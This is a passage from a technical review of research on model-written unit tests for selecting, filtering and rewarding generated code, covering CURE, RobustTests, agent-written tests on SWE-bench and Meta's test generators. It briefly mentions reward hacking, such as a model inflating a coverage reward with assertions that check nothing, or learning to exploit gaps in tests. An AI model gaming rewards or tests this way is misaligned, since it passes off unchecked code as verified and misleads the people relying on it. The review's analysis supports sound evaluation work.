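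When the guarantee is true, the sceptical prompt can produce tests that fail correct programs. For example, if a problem promises a sorted list, a correct program may use binary search, which works only on sorted data, and would then fail a test with an unsorted list. The researchers used the sceptical tests only to look for disagreement with the normal ones and reported no selected accuracy for them, so it is unknown whether the prompt helps overall.

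### More tests against independent evidence

Generating more tests from the same prompt barely reduced the share of correct candidates that were missed. Going from 5 to 30 tests left it unchanged on HumanEval+ with the 7B model and lowered it by 2.59 points on MBPP. If the model writing the tests treats lists as always sorted, most of the extra tests will use sorted lists too.

He and colleagues compared this with methods that gave the selector other evidence. The table shows the results for the 7B model on HumanEval+ with the false sentence in place.

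| Change to the procedure | Selected accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.03% | – |
| More tests from the same test writer | 78.00% | +0.97 |
| More candidates | 76.67% | −0.36 |
| New programs, ranked by the original tests | 77.70% | +0.67 |
| New programs, preferred in near-ties | 81.08% | +4.05 |
| A model reviews the programs | 81.76% | +4.73 |
| Several reviews from different angles | 82.43% | +5.40 |

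The model wrote the new programs from a prompt that included a warning against relying on convenient assumptions, such as sorted input. Preferring these programs in near-ties means choosing one if the share of tests it passes is within 20 percentage points of the best. In the last two rows, GPT-4o-mini read each program and judged whether it relied on unjustified assumptions, and the selector combined that judgment with the test results.

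The last three methods changed the choice only on problems that a simple classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier mainly used patterns in the test results, such as how many candidates shared the top score. When the researchers trained it on some models and tried it on others, the fifth of HumanEval+ problems it rated riskiest included 64–80% of the problems where a correct candidate had been missed.

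The larger gains came from experiments in which the prompt for new programs and the reviewer's prompt both contained the original description, without the false sentence. A working system that had this correct description could use it from the start. When He and colleagues gave the reviewer the false description instead, the gain in that comparison shrank only from 4.05 to 3.38 points, but the reviewer could still choose programs that the model had written from the correct description.

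The gains are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a set of 148 problems, so 5.40 points would be eight problems. With other models and on MBPP, independent evidence added between 2.08 and 4.70 points, while methods that still selected programs by the original tests added at most 0.67. On LiveCodeBench, independent evidence added nothing with the 7B model, 0.67 points with the 14B model and 1.36 with the 32B model.

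## Experiments that use the tests to filter or reward training

When generated tests select a program, researchers can immediately check the choice against the benchmark's hidden tests. Measuring how generated tests affect training takes longer, because researchers must first train a model on programs that the tests filtered or rewarded, then check how well it writes code by itself. Gureja and colleagues did this for the minimal, structured and contrastive prompts.

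They trained Cohere's Command 7B, a fairly small model, starting from a base version that had only learned to predict text. In most runs, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, the candidate solutions and the tests. Each training set usually contained 70,000 filtered solutions, 70,000 examples from public collections of contest problems, and a small share of non-code data. Only the filtered solutions changed between experiments, so the filter would probably have had a larger effect without the other data.

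The scores are averages over three training runs and six benchmarks, and larger benchmarks count for more. The benchmarks contain 3,883 problems, about 71% of them in Python. BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench supply just over half of the 3,883.

### Harder suites and more tests

The gains mentioned earlier come from runs with τ = 1, where structured suites raised pass@1 by about 3 points over minimal ones and contrastive suites added about 1 more. The model trained with contrastive suites finished 7 points above the base model. Training with minimal suites therefore gained only about 3 points over the base, about the same as the further gain from switching to structured suites.

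The training sets were the same size, but each prompt selected a different mixture of problems as well as different solutions, because a problem stayed in only if one of its solutions passed the suite. Gureja and colleagues reported the difficulty of the remaining problems only for a separate experiment on the number of tests.

That experiment kept the test writer and the prompt the same and varied the number of tests a solution had to pass from one to four. Two tests beat one by 3 points, but three or four did worse than two. Cohere's Command A then rated the difficulty of each surviving problem from 1 to 5. The more tests a solution had to pass, the fewer hard problems remained, as the a^k calculation predicts if expected outputs are wrong more often on hard problems.

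Gureja and colleagues also varied problem difficulty directly. They compared a training set of 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems with one of 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy problems. To find enough hard problems, they lowered τ to 0.6. Training on the harder set still gave scores 6 points higher on average, twice the gain from structured suites.

#### How eight tests could help when four did harm

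A structured suite has about eight tests, so its success is puzzling if going from two tests to three already does harm. If each test is independently valid with probability 0.85, as in the earlier calculation, a correct program passes both tests in a suite of two 72% of the time, but passes all eight in a structured suite only 27% of the time. To keep the pass rate at 72% with eight tests, each test would have to be valid with probability 0.96.

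Structured tests may come closer to that figure than minimal ones, since the test writer sees a candidate solution. Invalid tests may also cluster in a few suites, which would make the extra tests less harmful. Or the extra tests may reject enough wrong programs to outweigh the loss of correct ones.

A less favourable explanation is that the test writer copies the candidate's behaviour into the tests. If the pipeline uses those tests to filter the same candidate, it passes even when it is wrong. More hard problems would then stay in the training set, some of them with wrong solutions. The trained model could improve despite those wrong solutions, since harder problems added 6 points.

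The pipeline could also allow the model several attempts at hard problems, with the test results from each failed attempt as feedback. A more extensive test suite gives more feedback, which might lead the model to a correct solution or to an incorrect one that passes an invalid test.

The design can't separate these explanations. Gureja and colleagues don't say which of the three prompts they used to generate the tests in the experiment with one to four tests. Comparing eight minimal tests with eight structured ones on the same problems would settle part of the question.

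### Lower pass thresholds

Gureja and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, again with 70,000 solutions each time. Thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 gave better results than 1 in most of the four programming languages. A lower threshold readmits correct programs that failed an invalid test, and it probably also readmits hard problems, so the improvement has at least two possible causes.

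They then compared τ = 1 with τ = 0.7 for each prompt on LBPP, a fairly difficult benchmark written by people. Lowering the threshold reduced the score by 0.5 points with the minimal suites, but raised it by about 1 point with the structured suites and by less with the contrastive ones. The researchers conclude that weak tests need a strict threshold, while stronger tests can reject bad programs even at a lower one.

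That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. LBPP has 633 problems, so the two differences amount to about three and six problems, and chance could explain both. The effect of a threshold also depends on how many tests each suite has, because a solution can only fail a whole number of them.

| Tests in the suite | Failures allowed at τ = 0.6 | At τ = 0.7 | At τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
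| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A program that fails one of three tests has passed 67%, so τ = 0.7 still rejects it. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 changed nothing for minimal suites with exactly three tests, but a program could now fail two tests in a structured suite of eight and still be accepted. The LBPP comparison therefore can't show whether minimal tests are too weak for a lower threshold or too few. A pipeline with small suites would do better to set a maximum number of failures rather than a pass rate.

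### Several test writers, and judges that run no tests

In another experiment, three models wrote the tests instead of one, while the problems and the number and difficulty of the tests stayed the same. Pass@1 rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but fell by 1 point in Python and 0.1 points in JavaScript. With the weights Gureja and colleagues use for their overall average, the net change is a loss of about 0.3 points. The gain in C++ may be real, but it amounts to only about 11 of 375 problems.

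They also replaced the tests with a model's judgement. GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet read several attempts at each problem and, without running any code, picked one it considered correct. The models trained on these picks did about as well as the model trained with structured suites, and better than the one trained with minimal suites.

The judges and the structured suites led to similar scores, though they chose quite different data. Only about a third of the data chosen by either judge was also chosen by the structured suites, and the two judges' choices overlapped by 49%. The structured suites' score is therefore hard to credit to the particular bugs they caught.

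### Passing and failing solutions to the same problems

In an experiment mentioned earlier, Gureja and colleagues collected 41,000 samples for which they had both a passing and a failing solution. They trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones, so both models saw the same problems. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher.

The failing solutions were mostly broken programs, so a subtle bug like the one in `sorted(xs)[-2]` presumably does less damage than the 3 points suggest. The "passing" solutions passed only 85% of their tests on average, so some of them must have failed a test. The sample also leaves out the hardest problems, because it includes only problems for which DeepSeek-V3 produced a passing solution.

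Solutions that fail some tests can apparently still be useful for training. When the researchers trained on two or five solutions per problem instead of one, the average score rose, even though the solutions passed only about half of their tests on average. Using more solutions per problem presumably provided more training examples, which may explain the gain.

### Why a better-trained model is indirect evidence

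Filtering training data with tests changes how many of the solutions are correct, how varied they are, and which problems the model trains on. All three affect the trained model's pass@1, so a prompt could produce tests that catch more bugs and still lead to a worse model if those tests also remove hard problems.

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions and reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems from the CodeContests collection. The tests came with the collection and were not written by a model for the experiment.

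| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.59% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.34% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.53% |

Training on failed solutions beat training on the same number of passing ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions were for harder problems. The reasoning before a wrong program may also be largely sound, so the model can still learn from it. The trained model's score can therefore make the tests look harmful even if they sorted the programs well.

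Training on the failed solutions gave better results here, whereas training on the passing ones did better by 3 points in the experiment by Gureja and colleagues. The difference makes sense because only their experiment used the same problems for both sets of solutions.

#### The result from OpenThoughts

Another apparent conflict comes from *OpenThoughts* (2025), in which Guha, Marten and colleagues searched for the best way to build training data for reasoning models. Gureja and colleagues cite it as finding no improvement from filtering with model-written unit tests, but the filters for code answers listed for its main experiment don't include unit tests. Those filters selected answers by length, a text classifier, agreement among 16 answers, or a verdict from GPT-4o-mini, among other criteria.

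For each filter, they started with 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1, kept 31,600 that met the criterion, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They compared each resulting model with one trained on a random half of the answers and one trained on all of them. In code, maths and science, no filter beat the full set by enough to justify discarding answers. In maths, the model trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct averaged 61.4 on the benchmarks, below the 64.8 of the model trained on a random half.

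The full set was twice as large as the filtered ones, so the result means that filtering did not make up for the data it removed. This is compatible with the gains from structured suites, because Gureja and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. They did not train a model on unfiltered solutions, and the closest they came was a threshold of 0.1. Their experiments can therefore show that one filter beats another, but not how much a pipeline gains from filtering.

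A more direct experiment would give each prompt the same problems, use each prompt's tests to select one solution per problem, and check those solutions with trusted tests before any training. This would measure how many wrong programs each prompt's tests accept, and how many problems are lost because the tests reject every correct program.

### CURE: training the coder and the test writer together

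In reinforcement learning, tests that accept a wrong program can reward the same mistake many times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, mostly avoid this danger by keeping model-written tests out of the reward for code. Their method, CURE, trains one model in both roles:

1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem.
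2. Every program runs on the new tests and on a set of trusted tests that comes with the problem.
3. Each program earns a reward equal to the number of trusted tests it passes. A program that passes all of them counts as correct.
4. If all the correct programs pass a new test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it.
5. If any correct program fails a new test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

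To see how the rule for tests works in the running example, suppose the model has written some correct programs and two wrong ones. The first is `sorted(xs)[-2]`. The second, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, removes repeated values but crashes when fewer than two remain.

| Test | Correct programs | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2], expects 2 | pass | passes | passes | 0 |
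| [5,5,3], expects 3 | pass | fails | passes | +1 |
| [4,4,4], expects None | pass | fails | fails | +2 |
| [5,5,3], expects 5 | fail | passes | fails | −1 |
| [7], expects 7 | fail | fails | fails | 0 |

The invalid test on [7] earns the same reward as the valid but easy test on [3,1,2]. This does no harm when tests only rank programs, but it does in a filter with τ = 1. CURE's reward therefore trains a model to write tests for choosing among programs, and those tests may work less well in a strict filter.

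Wang and colleagues derive the rule from selection. Let p be the share of tests that are valid, u the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and v the chance that it passes an invalid one. A correct program's expected lead over a wrong one, per test, is

μ = p(1 − u) − (1 − p)v

The first term covers valid tests that the wrong program fails, and the second covers invalid tests that it passes. This is the lead a − s from the earlier calculation. If μ is positive, the correct program's chance of winning with m independent tests is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). This bound is very loose. For μ = 0.25 and 100 tests it is 54%, but the true chance is close to 100%.

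The rule can reward invalid tests on hard problems. If all 16 programs are wrong, there is no correct program to expose an invalid test, and the highest reward goes to tests that every program fails, including those with nonsensical expected outputs. Training would have to skip such problems to avoid rewarding these tests.

#### What the training changed

The training set had 4,500 fairly easy contest problems. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before and after training. For the last column, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, and the program that passed the most tests became the answer.

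| Benchmark | Valid tests | Single program correct | Selected program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.4% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 60.2% |
| MBPP | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.3% → 78.5% | 83.2% → 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% → 81.4% | 33.5% → 40.5% | 45.1% → 50.5% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% → 86.0% | 25.6% → 32.1% | 33.4% → 44.4% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% → 82.3% | 7.3% → 12.1% | 12.5% → 25.9% |

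The share of valid tests rose by much more than the accuracy of the selected programs. On LiveCodeBench, the share of valid tests more than doubled, but the accuracy of the selected programs rose by 5.4 points, less than the 7.0-point gain for a single program. The last column reflects improvements in both the tests and the programs, so it doesn't isolate the value of the tests.

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler reward that gave a test 1 point if all the correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise, but it worked less well than CURE's rule. After training with the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests and 14.7% of the invalid ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's rule. Rewarding validity alone lets the model succeed with easy tests like [3,1,2].

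The prompt for writing tests also differs from the minimal prompt. It instructs the model to write one test at a time, starting with an input it can handle reliably, computing the output step by step, and changing the input if it is unsure. The tests are also meant to distinguish correct code from incorrect code. These instructions seem a sensible way to limit wrong expected outputs while avoiding trivial inputs, but Wang and colleagues did not test them separately.

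#### Doing without trusted tests

CURE needs no reference solutions, but it depends on trusted tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that training without reference code can still rely on reference supervision.

In a separate run, Wang and colleagues replaced the trusted tests in the reward for code with tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model that CURE had already trained. They used these tests to reward Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps, and the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. This is encouraging evidence that model-written tests can serve as a reward, although the test writer had learned from trusted tests. Only the quality of the tests protected against rewarding wrong code, and 150 steps may be too few for a model to learn to exploit their gaps.

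#### Stricter and looser rewards for tests

*ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests for reported bugs, using a reward that puts more weight on validity. A test gets no reward unless it fails on the code with the bug and passes on the repaired code. If it meets both conditions, its reward rises with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct repairs it accepts and the share of wrong repairs it rejects. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

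*Ockhamareto* (2026) describes a reward for whole test suites that gives a weight of 0.2 to the share of tests that pass on the reference solution and 0.8 to the mutation score. The reward excludes coverage because a model could raise it with assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code but barely check the answer.

The low weight on validity could be a problem for filtering. A suite of eight tests, one of them invalid, would earn 0.975 out of 1 if its mutation score were perfect, but at τ = 1 it would reject every correct program.

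### Tests aimed at known faulty programs

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, do use model-written tests to reward code, but they replace the expected outputs. Their method, RobustTests, starts with contest problems that already have a correct solution and some tests:

1. A model, Kimi K2, writes faulty programs with subtle mistakes, such as a missed boundary case.
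2. The pipeline keeps the programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and only one for each pattern of failures.
3. The model sees the problem, the correct solution and faulty code. It writes as many tests as it can that the solution passes and the faulty code fails.
4. A validator program discards inputs that break the problem's rules. The correct solution then recomputes every expected output, and the pipeline drops tests that catch none of the faulty programs.
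5. The pipeline groups the remaining tests, old and new, by which faulty programs they catch, and picks about 40 from across the groups.

In the running example, the prompt could present `sorted(xs)[-2]` as the faulty program. If the model suggested the input [5,5,3] with an expected output of 5, the correct solution's output of 3 would replace the 5, and the test would catch the bug.

The contrastive and RobustTests prompts both call for tests that candidates fail. Only the RobustTests prompt identifies which candidates are wrong, so it never requires a correct program to fail.

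#### Partial credit

A program earns 1.1 if it passes every test and −0.1 if it passes none. Otherwise it earns a tenth of the share that it passes. (The printed formula gives 1.1 for passing exactly one test, which must be a slip.)

Partial credit helps when a suite contains an invalid test. Suppose a suite has correct expected outputs for [3,1,2], [5,5,3] and [4,4,4], but wrongly expects 7 for [7]. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program and `sorted(xs)[-2]` both get zero. With partial credit, the correct program passes three of the four tests and gets 0.075, while the faulty one passes one and gets 0.025. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same problem and normally rescales them, so even this small difference can guide training.

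The small scale also limits the reward for wrong code. A program that passes 39 of 40 tests gets a reward of about 0.1, compared with 1.1 for passing all 40. But if no attempt passes every test, a nearly correct program can still have the highest reward in its group.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems of medium difficulty, with about 40 tests for each. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench.

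| Tests used as the reward | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02% | 67.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% |

The full method scored 3 points higher than the baseline, which used the existing tests and an all-or-nothing reward. About 2.4 of those points came from the method's tests and about 0.6 from partial credit. Partial credit helped twice as much without the validator, when more of the tests were invalid. Most of these gaps are small, and the researchers do not report repeated training runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single difference.

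With the number of tests kept at about 40, choosing a more varied set from the existing tests raised the score from 65.41% to 66.91% under the all-or-nothing reward. Adding the new tests without choosing for variety gave 66.82%. Tests from a plain request, checked and revised using the correct solution, gave 65.75%. The faulty programs in the prompt may therefore have added about one percentage point, although the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

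#### Invalid tests that survive

The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the rest by hand and found that about 10% were invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly and independently, only 1.5% of suites with 40 tests would have no invalid tests, and correct programs would almost never earn the full reward. Training worked much better than that would predict, so the invalid tests are probably concentrated in a minority of problems.

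One test that they print as an example of a recomputed output appears to be invalid itself. The problem concerns a tree, a network of points without loops. The input gives each point's total distance to all the others, and the program must find the length of every edge. The problem guarantees that the lengths are whole numbers.

In the example, six points lie in a row, and their sums are 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. Moving from the first point to the second brings you closer to five points and further from one, so their sums must differ by four times the length of the edge between them. They differ by 3, which would make the edge ¾ long. The correct solution still returned whole numbers for this invalid input, and the pipeline recorded them as the expected output. Another correct program could return different numbers and fail the test.

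## Tests written by coding agents and in company pipelines

In the experiments on selection and training, a fixed procedure ran every test and acted on the result. A coding agent can choose to write no tests, or to ignore a test that fails. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 recorded runs to see how agents make these choices.

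The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its patch (code change) passes the benchmark's own tests. All agents worked through mini-SWE-agent, a simple command-line program. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but otherwise leaves testing to the model.

### How often agents write tests

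Six models from late 2025 each tried every issue once with the standard prompt. The last two columns of the table are averages over the runs with test files, calculated from the published totals. "Prints" are statements that display a value from the running program.

| Model | Runs with new test files | Issues solved | Assertions per run | Prints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
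| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest issues, but the models differ in many other ways. Within a single model, writing test files was only weakly related to solving the issue. Claude wrote them in 84.9% of the runs that solved the issue and 79.7% of the others, while Kimi's two rates were almost equal. Agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. Hard issues probably lead to more testing, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the tests helped.

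The 2.4% figure may also understate how much GPT-5.2 tested its code, because it counts only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. It leaves out the project's existing tests and any short checks that the agent typed into the command line.

Across the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, prints outnumbered assertions by five to one. Two lines from the running example show the difference:

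```python
print(second_largest([5, 5, 3]))
assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3
```

With the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]`, the first line displays 5, while the second line fails. An agent that reads the 5 may notice the bug. But if the file contained only the first line, a pipeline that only checks whether the file runs without an error would accept the faulty program. Many of these test files are therefore more useful for inspecting a program's behaviour than for checking it automatically.

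### Asking agents for more or fewer test files

To find out whether writing tests changes the outcome, Chen, Peng and colleagues reran four of the models on the 500 issues with changed prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file. They told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none, and removed the advice about edge cases. The table compares each model with its own earlier runs. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

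| Model | Instruction | Runs that changed as asked | Issues solved | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
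| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

Gemini started writing test files for only 36.8% of issues because it already wrote them for most of the rest. That 36.8% is 184 of the 190 issues where it hadn't written any. None of the changes in the number of solved issues was statistically significant. The changes in token use were significant for the other three models but not for Gemini. Kimi also made 35.4% fewer model calls per issue.

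GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved before. Each model ran only once per issue with each prompt, so chance could explain many of these changes.

The effect on DeepSeek may be larger than its overall loss of nine solutions. On the 373 issues where it stopped writing test files, it gained 28 solutions and lost 49, a net loss of 21. Gains on other issues, mostly ones where it wrote no test files in either run, offset part of that loss. This suggests that the tests had been useful, but it's weaker evidence than the full comparison because the agent's behaviour determined which issues fell into each group. For example, a first run that went wrong early might have produced neither tests nor a solution, and a second attempt would then tend to do better with any prompt.

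Model-written tests may still be useful as an acceptance check despite these results. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured whether an instruction to write test files changed the agent's final patch. They didn't use the tests to accept or reject patches. Evaluating that use would require running the tests on correct and incorrect patches and counting the errors. Agents without new test files could also still run the project's existing tests. And an agent that tests its own patch has already seen the code. In earlier experiments, seeing the code made tests worse at detecting faults.

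Even the effect on the agents remains uncertain. Kimi's interval includes a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 of the 500 issues, which would be a lot to lose in exchange for halving the input tokens.

### REAgent: tests that decide whether to try again

Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *REAgent*, built a system in which the test results determine the next step:

1. An agent explores the project and rewrites the issue as a detailed requirement. This includes steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and a way to confirm the fix.
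2. The system writes a patch based on the requirement.
3. It writes ten test scripts. Each contains tests that should reproduce the problem and tests of behaviour that should stay the same.
4. If the patch passes all ten scripts, the system accepts it. Otherwise, an agent looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the requirement, and the system tries again with a revised version.

After four rounds without a patch that passes everything, the system uses the requirement whose patch passed the largest share of scripts.

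Kuang and colleagues checked the scripts against each benchmark's official fix. A script counted as correct if it reproduced the bug on the old code, passed after the fix, and contained only valid tests of unchanged behaviour. With a plain prompt, 12.97% of scripts were correct. With REAgent, 23.44% were correct after one round and 46.41% after four. Averaging the results printed for each model and benchmark gives slightly lower figures for REAgent, 22.4% and 43.5%. The improvement suggests a clearer description of the required behaviour helps the test writer, although the requirement also contains a proposed solution and details from the existing code.

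More than half the scripts were still wrong after four rounds, but a script that fails to reproduce the bug may still pass a correct patch, so requiring a patch to pass all ten may not be too strict. A false rejection also does less harm here than in a filter, because the system tries again and can fall back on the highest-scoring patch.

The next table compares REAgent with Trae-agent, the strongest of the five other systems on average, on 100 issues from each of three benchmarks.

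| Benchmark | Trae-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | REAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Trae-agent, Qwen-Plus | REAgent, Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 28% | 37% | 17% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 46% | 24% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 11% | 21% | 5% | 15% |

The average gain is 9.17 points, but it combines the effects of the requirement, the repeated attempts and the tests. To separate them, Kuang and colleagues replaced the patch-and-test step with a model that judged the requirement by reading it. The share of solved issues fell by 7.67 points on average. This is the closest estimate of the tests' contribution, but it is probably too high, because the share of patches that could be applied to the code also fell, by 24.67 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from trying out a patch, regardless of what the tests check.

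The gain might also be smaller with a better agent. In the runs that Chen, Peng and colleagues analysed, a reasoning version of DeepSeek v3.2 solved 60% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple mini-SWE-agent, while REAgent solved 46% of its sample. The samples and settings differ, but the systems that REAgent beat were not the best available. With DeepSeek, REAgent also cost more per solved issue than Trae-agent ($1.47 against $1.05).

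### TestGen-LLM and its filters

Companies also use models to add tests to software that already works. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe an early system of this kind, TestGen-LLM. It extended the tests that engineers had written for the Instagram and Facebook Android apps. Each new test had to get through several filters:

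1. It builds together with the app's code.
2. It passes on the current code.
3. It passes in all of five runs, which removes tests whose result varies by chance.
4. It covers at least one line that the existing tests miss.

An engineer then decided whether to add the test. In a trial on 86 test classes (groups of related tests), 75% of the classes gained at least one test that built, 57% gained at least one that also passed reliably, and 25% gained at least one that also added coverage. The paper's abstract presents these as shares of individual tests, which makes the model look much more reliable than it was. In actual use, only 4–5% of attempts to write a test passed every filter.

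TestGen-LLM improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes it worked on, and engineers accepted 73% of its suggestions. An accepted test may still be unable to catch a bug, but engineers did find some useless tests during review. One had no assertion, only a to-do comment to add one. It had passed the filters because running code raises coverage even if the test checks nothing.

The trial also compared four prompts. The one that later became the default gave the model the code and its existing tests and asked for more coverage. A second also asked for corner cases the existing tests had missed, a third included only the existing tests, and a fourth gave the model an unfinished statement to complete. Across two models, the default prompt produced seven tests that no other prompt produced with the same model. The prompt without the code produced three such tests, and the other two produced two each.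 These numbers are very small and depend on coverage, so they can't show which prompt catches the most bugs. But they suggest that using several prompts can produce more useful tests than using one.

### Regression tests and bug-finding tests

TestGen-LLM discarded every test that failed on the current code. Such a test may have revealed a bug, but Alshahwan and colleagues considered a wrong assertion more likely, and they had no automatic way to tell the two apart. The remaining tests were regression tests, which protect working behaviour from later changes.

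Suppose a correct version of the running example uses `set` to remove repeated values. A test that expects 3 for [5,5,3] passes and stays in the project. If a programmer later deletes `set`, the test fails and reveals the mistake. But if the code never had `set`, the test fails at the start and the filter discards it, as mutation testing would.

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this limitation the "Regression Only Trap". They define two kinds of test for a given version of a program:

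- A *hardening test* passes on this version, and would correctly fail on some possible faulty next version.
- A *catching test* fails on this version. It is a *strong* catching test if the program is at fault, rather than the test.

A hardening test can pass when it should fail. In an example by Harman and colleagues, a new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers. The test checks only `not locs`, which is true in Python for both an empty list and None. If a bug already sets the value to None, the test passes and gives false confidence. It will also miss the same bug in later versions.

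In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model wrote regression tests after seeing the description of each bug and its fix. Its tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected five. The comparison heavily favours the model, because the programmers had written general tests without knowing about those bugs.

TestGen-LLM's filters would be useless for deciding whether to accept a new candidate solution. They would keep only the tests the candidate passes, so the candidate would always pass the final suite.

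### Tests for planted faults

Meta's next system, ACH, generated tests to catch specific faults rather than to increase coverage. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B plant privacy bugs that the existing tests missed. In a second prompt, they gave the model the original code, the faulty version and the existing tests, and asked for new tests that pass on the original and fail on the faulty version.

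ACH produced 571 such tests from 10,795 classes of code. Almost half of them, 277, added no line coverage, so a filter like TestGen-LLM's would have discarded them even though each detected a fault that the existing tests missed. ACH's tests detected 15% of the planted faults, compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's, but this comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests to detect those faults.

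Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% possibly or definitely relevant. The WhatsApp team accepted 50 of 91 tests and the Messenger team 90 of 100, although the WhatsApp engineers rated their tests at least as relevant as the Messenger engineers rated theirs. Foster and colleagues suspect that the gap in acceptance reflects a difference in team culture. Acceptance rates are therefore a rough measure of quality.

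ACH still produces regression tests, because its prompt describes the original code as correct and the system keeps only tests that pass on it.

### Tests meant to fail on a new change

Meta has since tried to generate catching tests for code changes before they go live. These tests pass on the code before a change and fail on the code after it. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) focused on changes that another system had flagged as risky. Meta (2026) presents this work as a response to coding agents, which have sped up the writing and release of code.

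They tried two methods that use the change itself. One treats every change as if it were a bug and asks for a test that tells the old and new versions apart. The other has a model infer the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code, and list what could go wrong. The model then plants those mistakes in the old code and writes tests to detect them, and the system runs these tests on the real change. The table compares both methods with Meta's older systems, which used only the old code.

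| Method | Tests | Tests that passed before the change and failed after | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage filter | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, with coverage filter | 1,440 | 0.9% | – |
| ACH | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Change treated as a bug | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistakes inferred from the purpose | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Becker and colleagues report that methods given the code change produced about four times as many of these failures as ACH or TestGen-LLM with its coverage filter. Without the filter, TestGen-LLM did almost as well as the method that treats each change as a bug, so inferring the change's purpose seems to have made a larger difference than access to the change alone.

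They also looked at 13,001 tests that Meta's regression-test generator would normally discard because they failed on the new code. Only 29 passed on the old code. The rest failed on both versions, which supports the earlier assumption that when a test fails, the mistake is usually in the test.

#### From a failing test to a real bug

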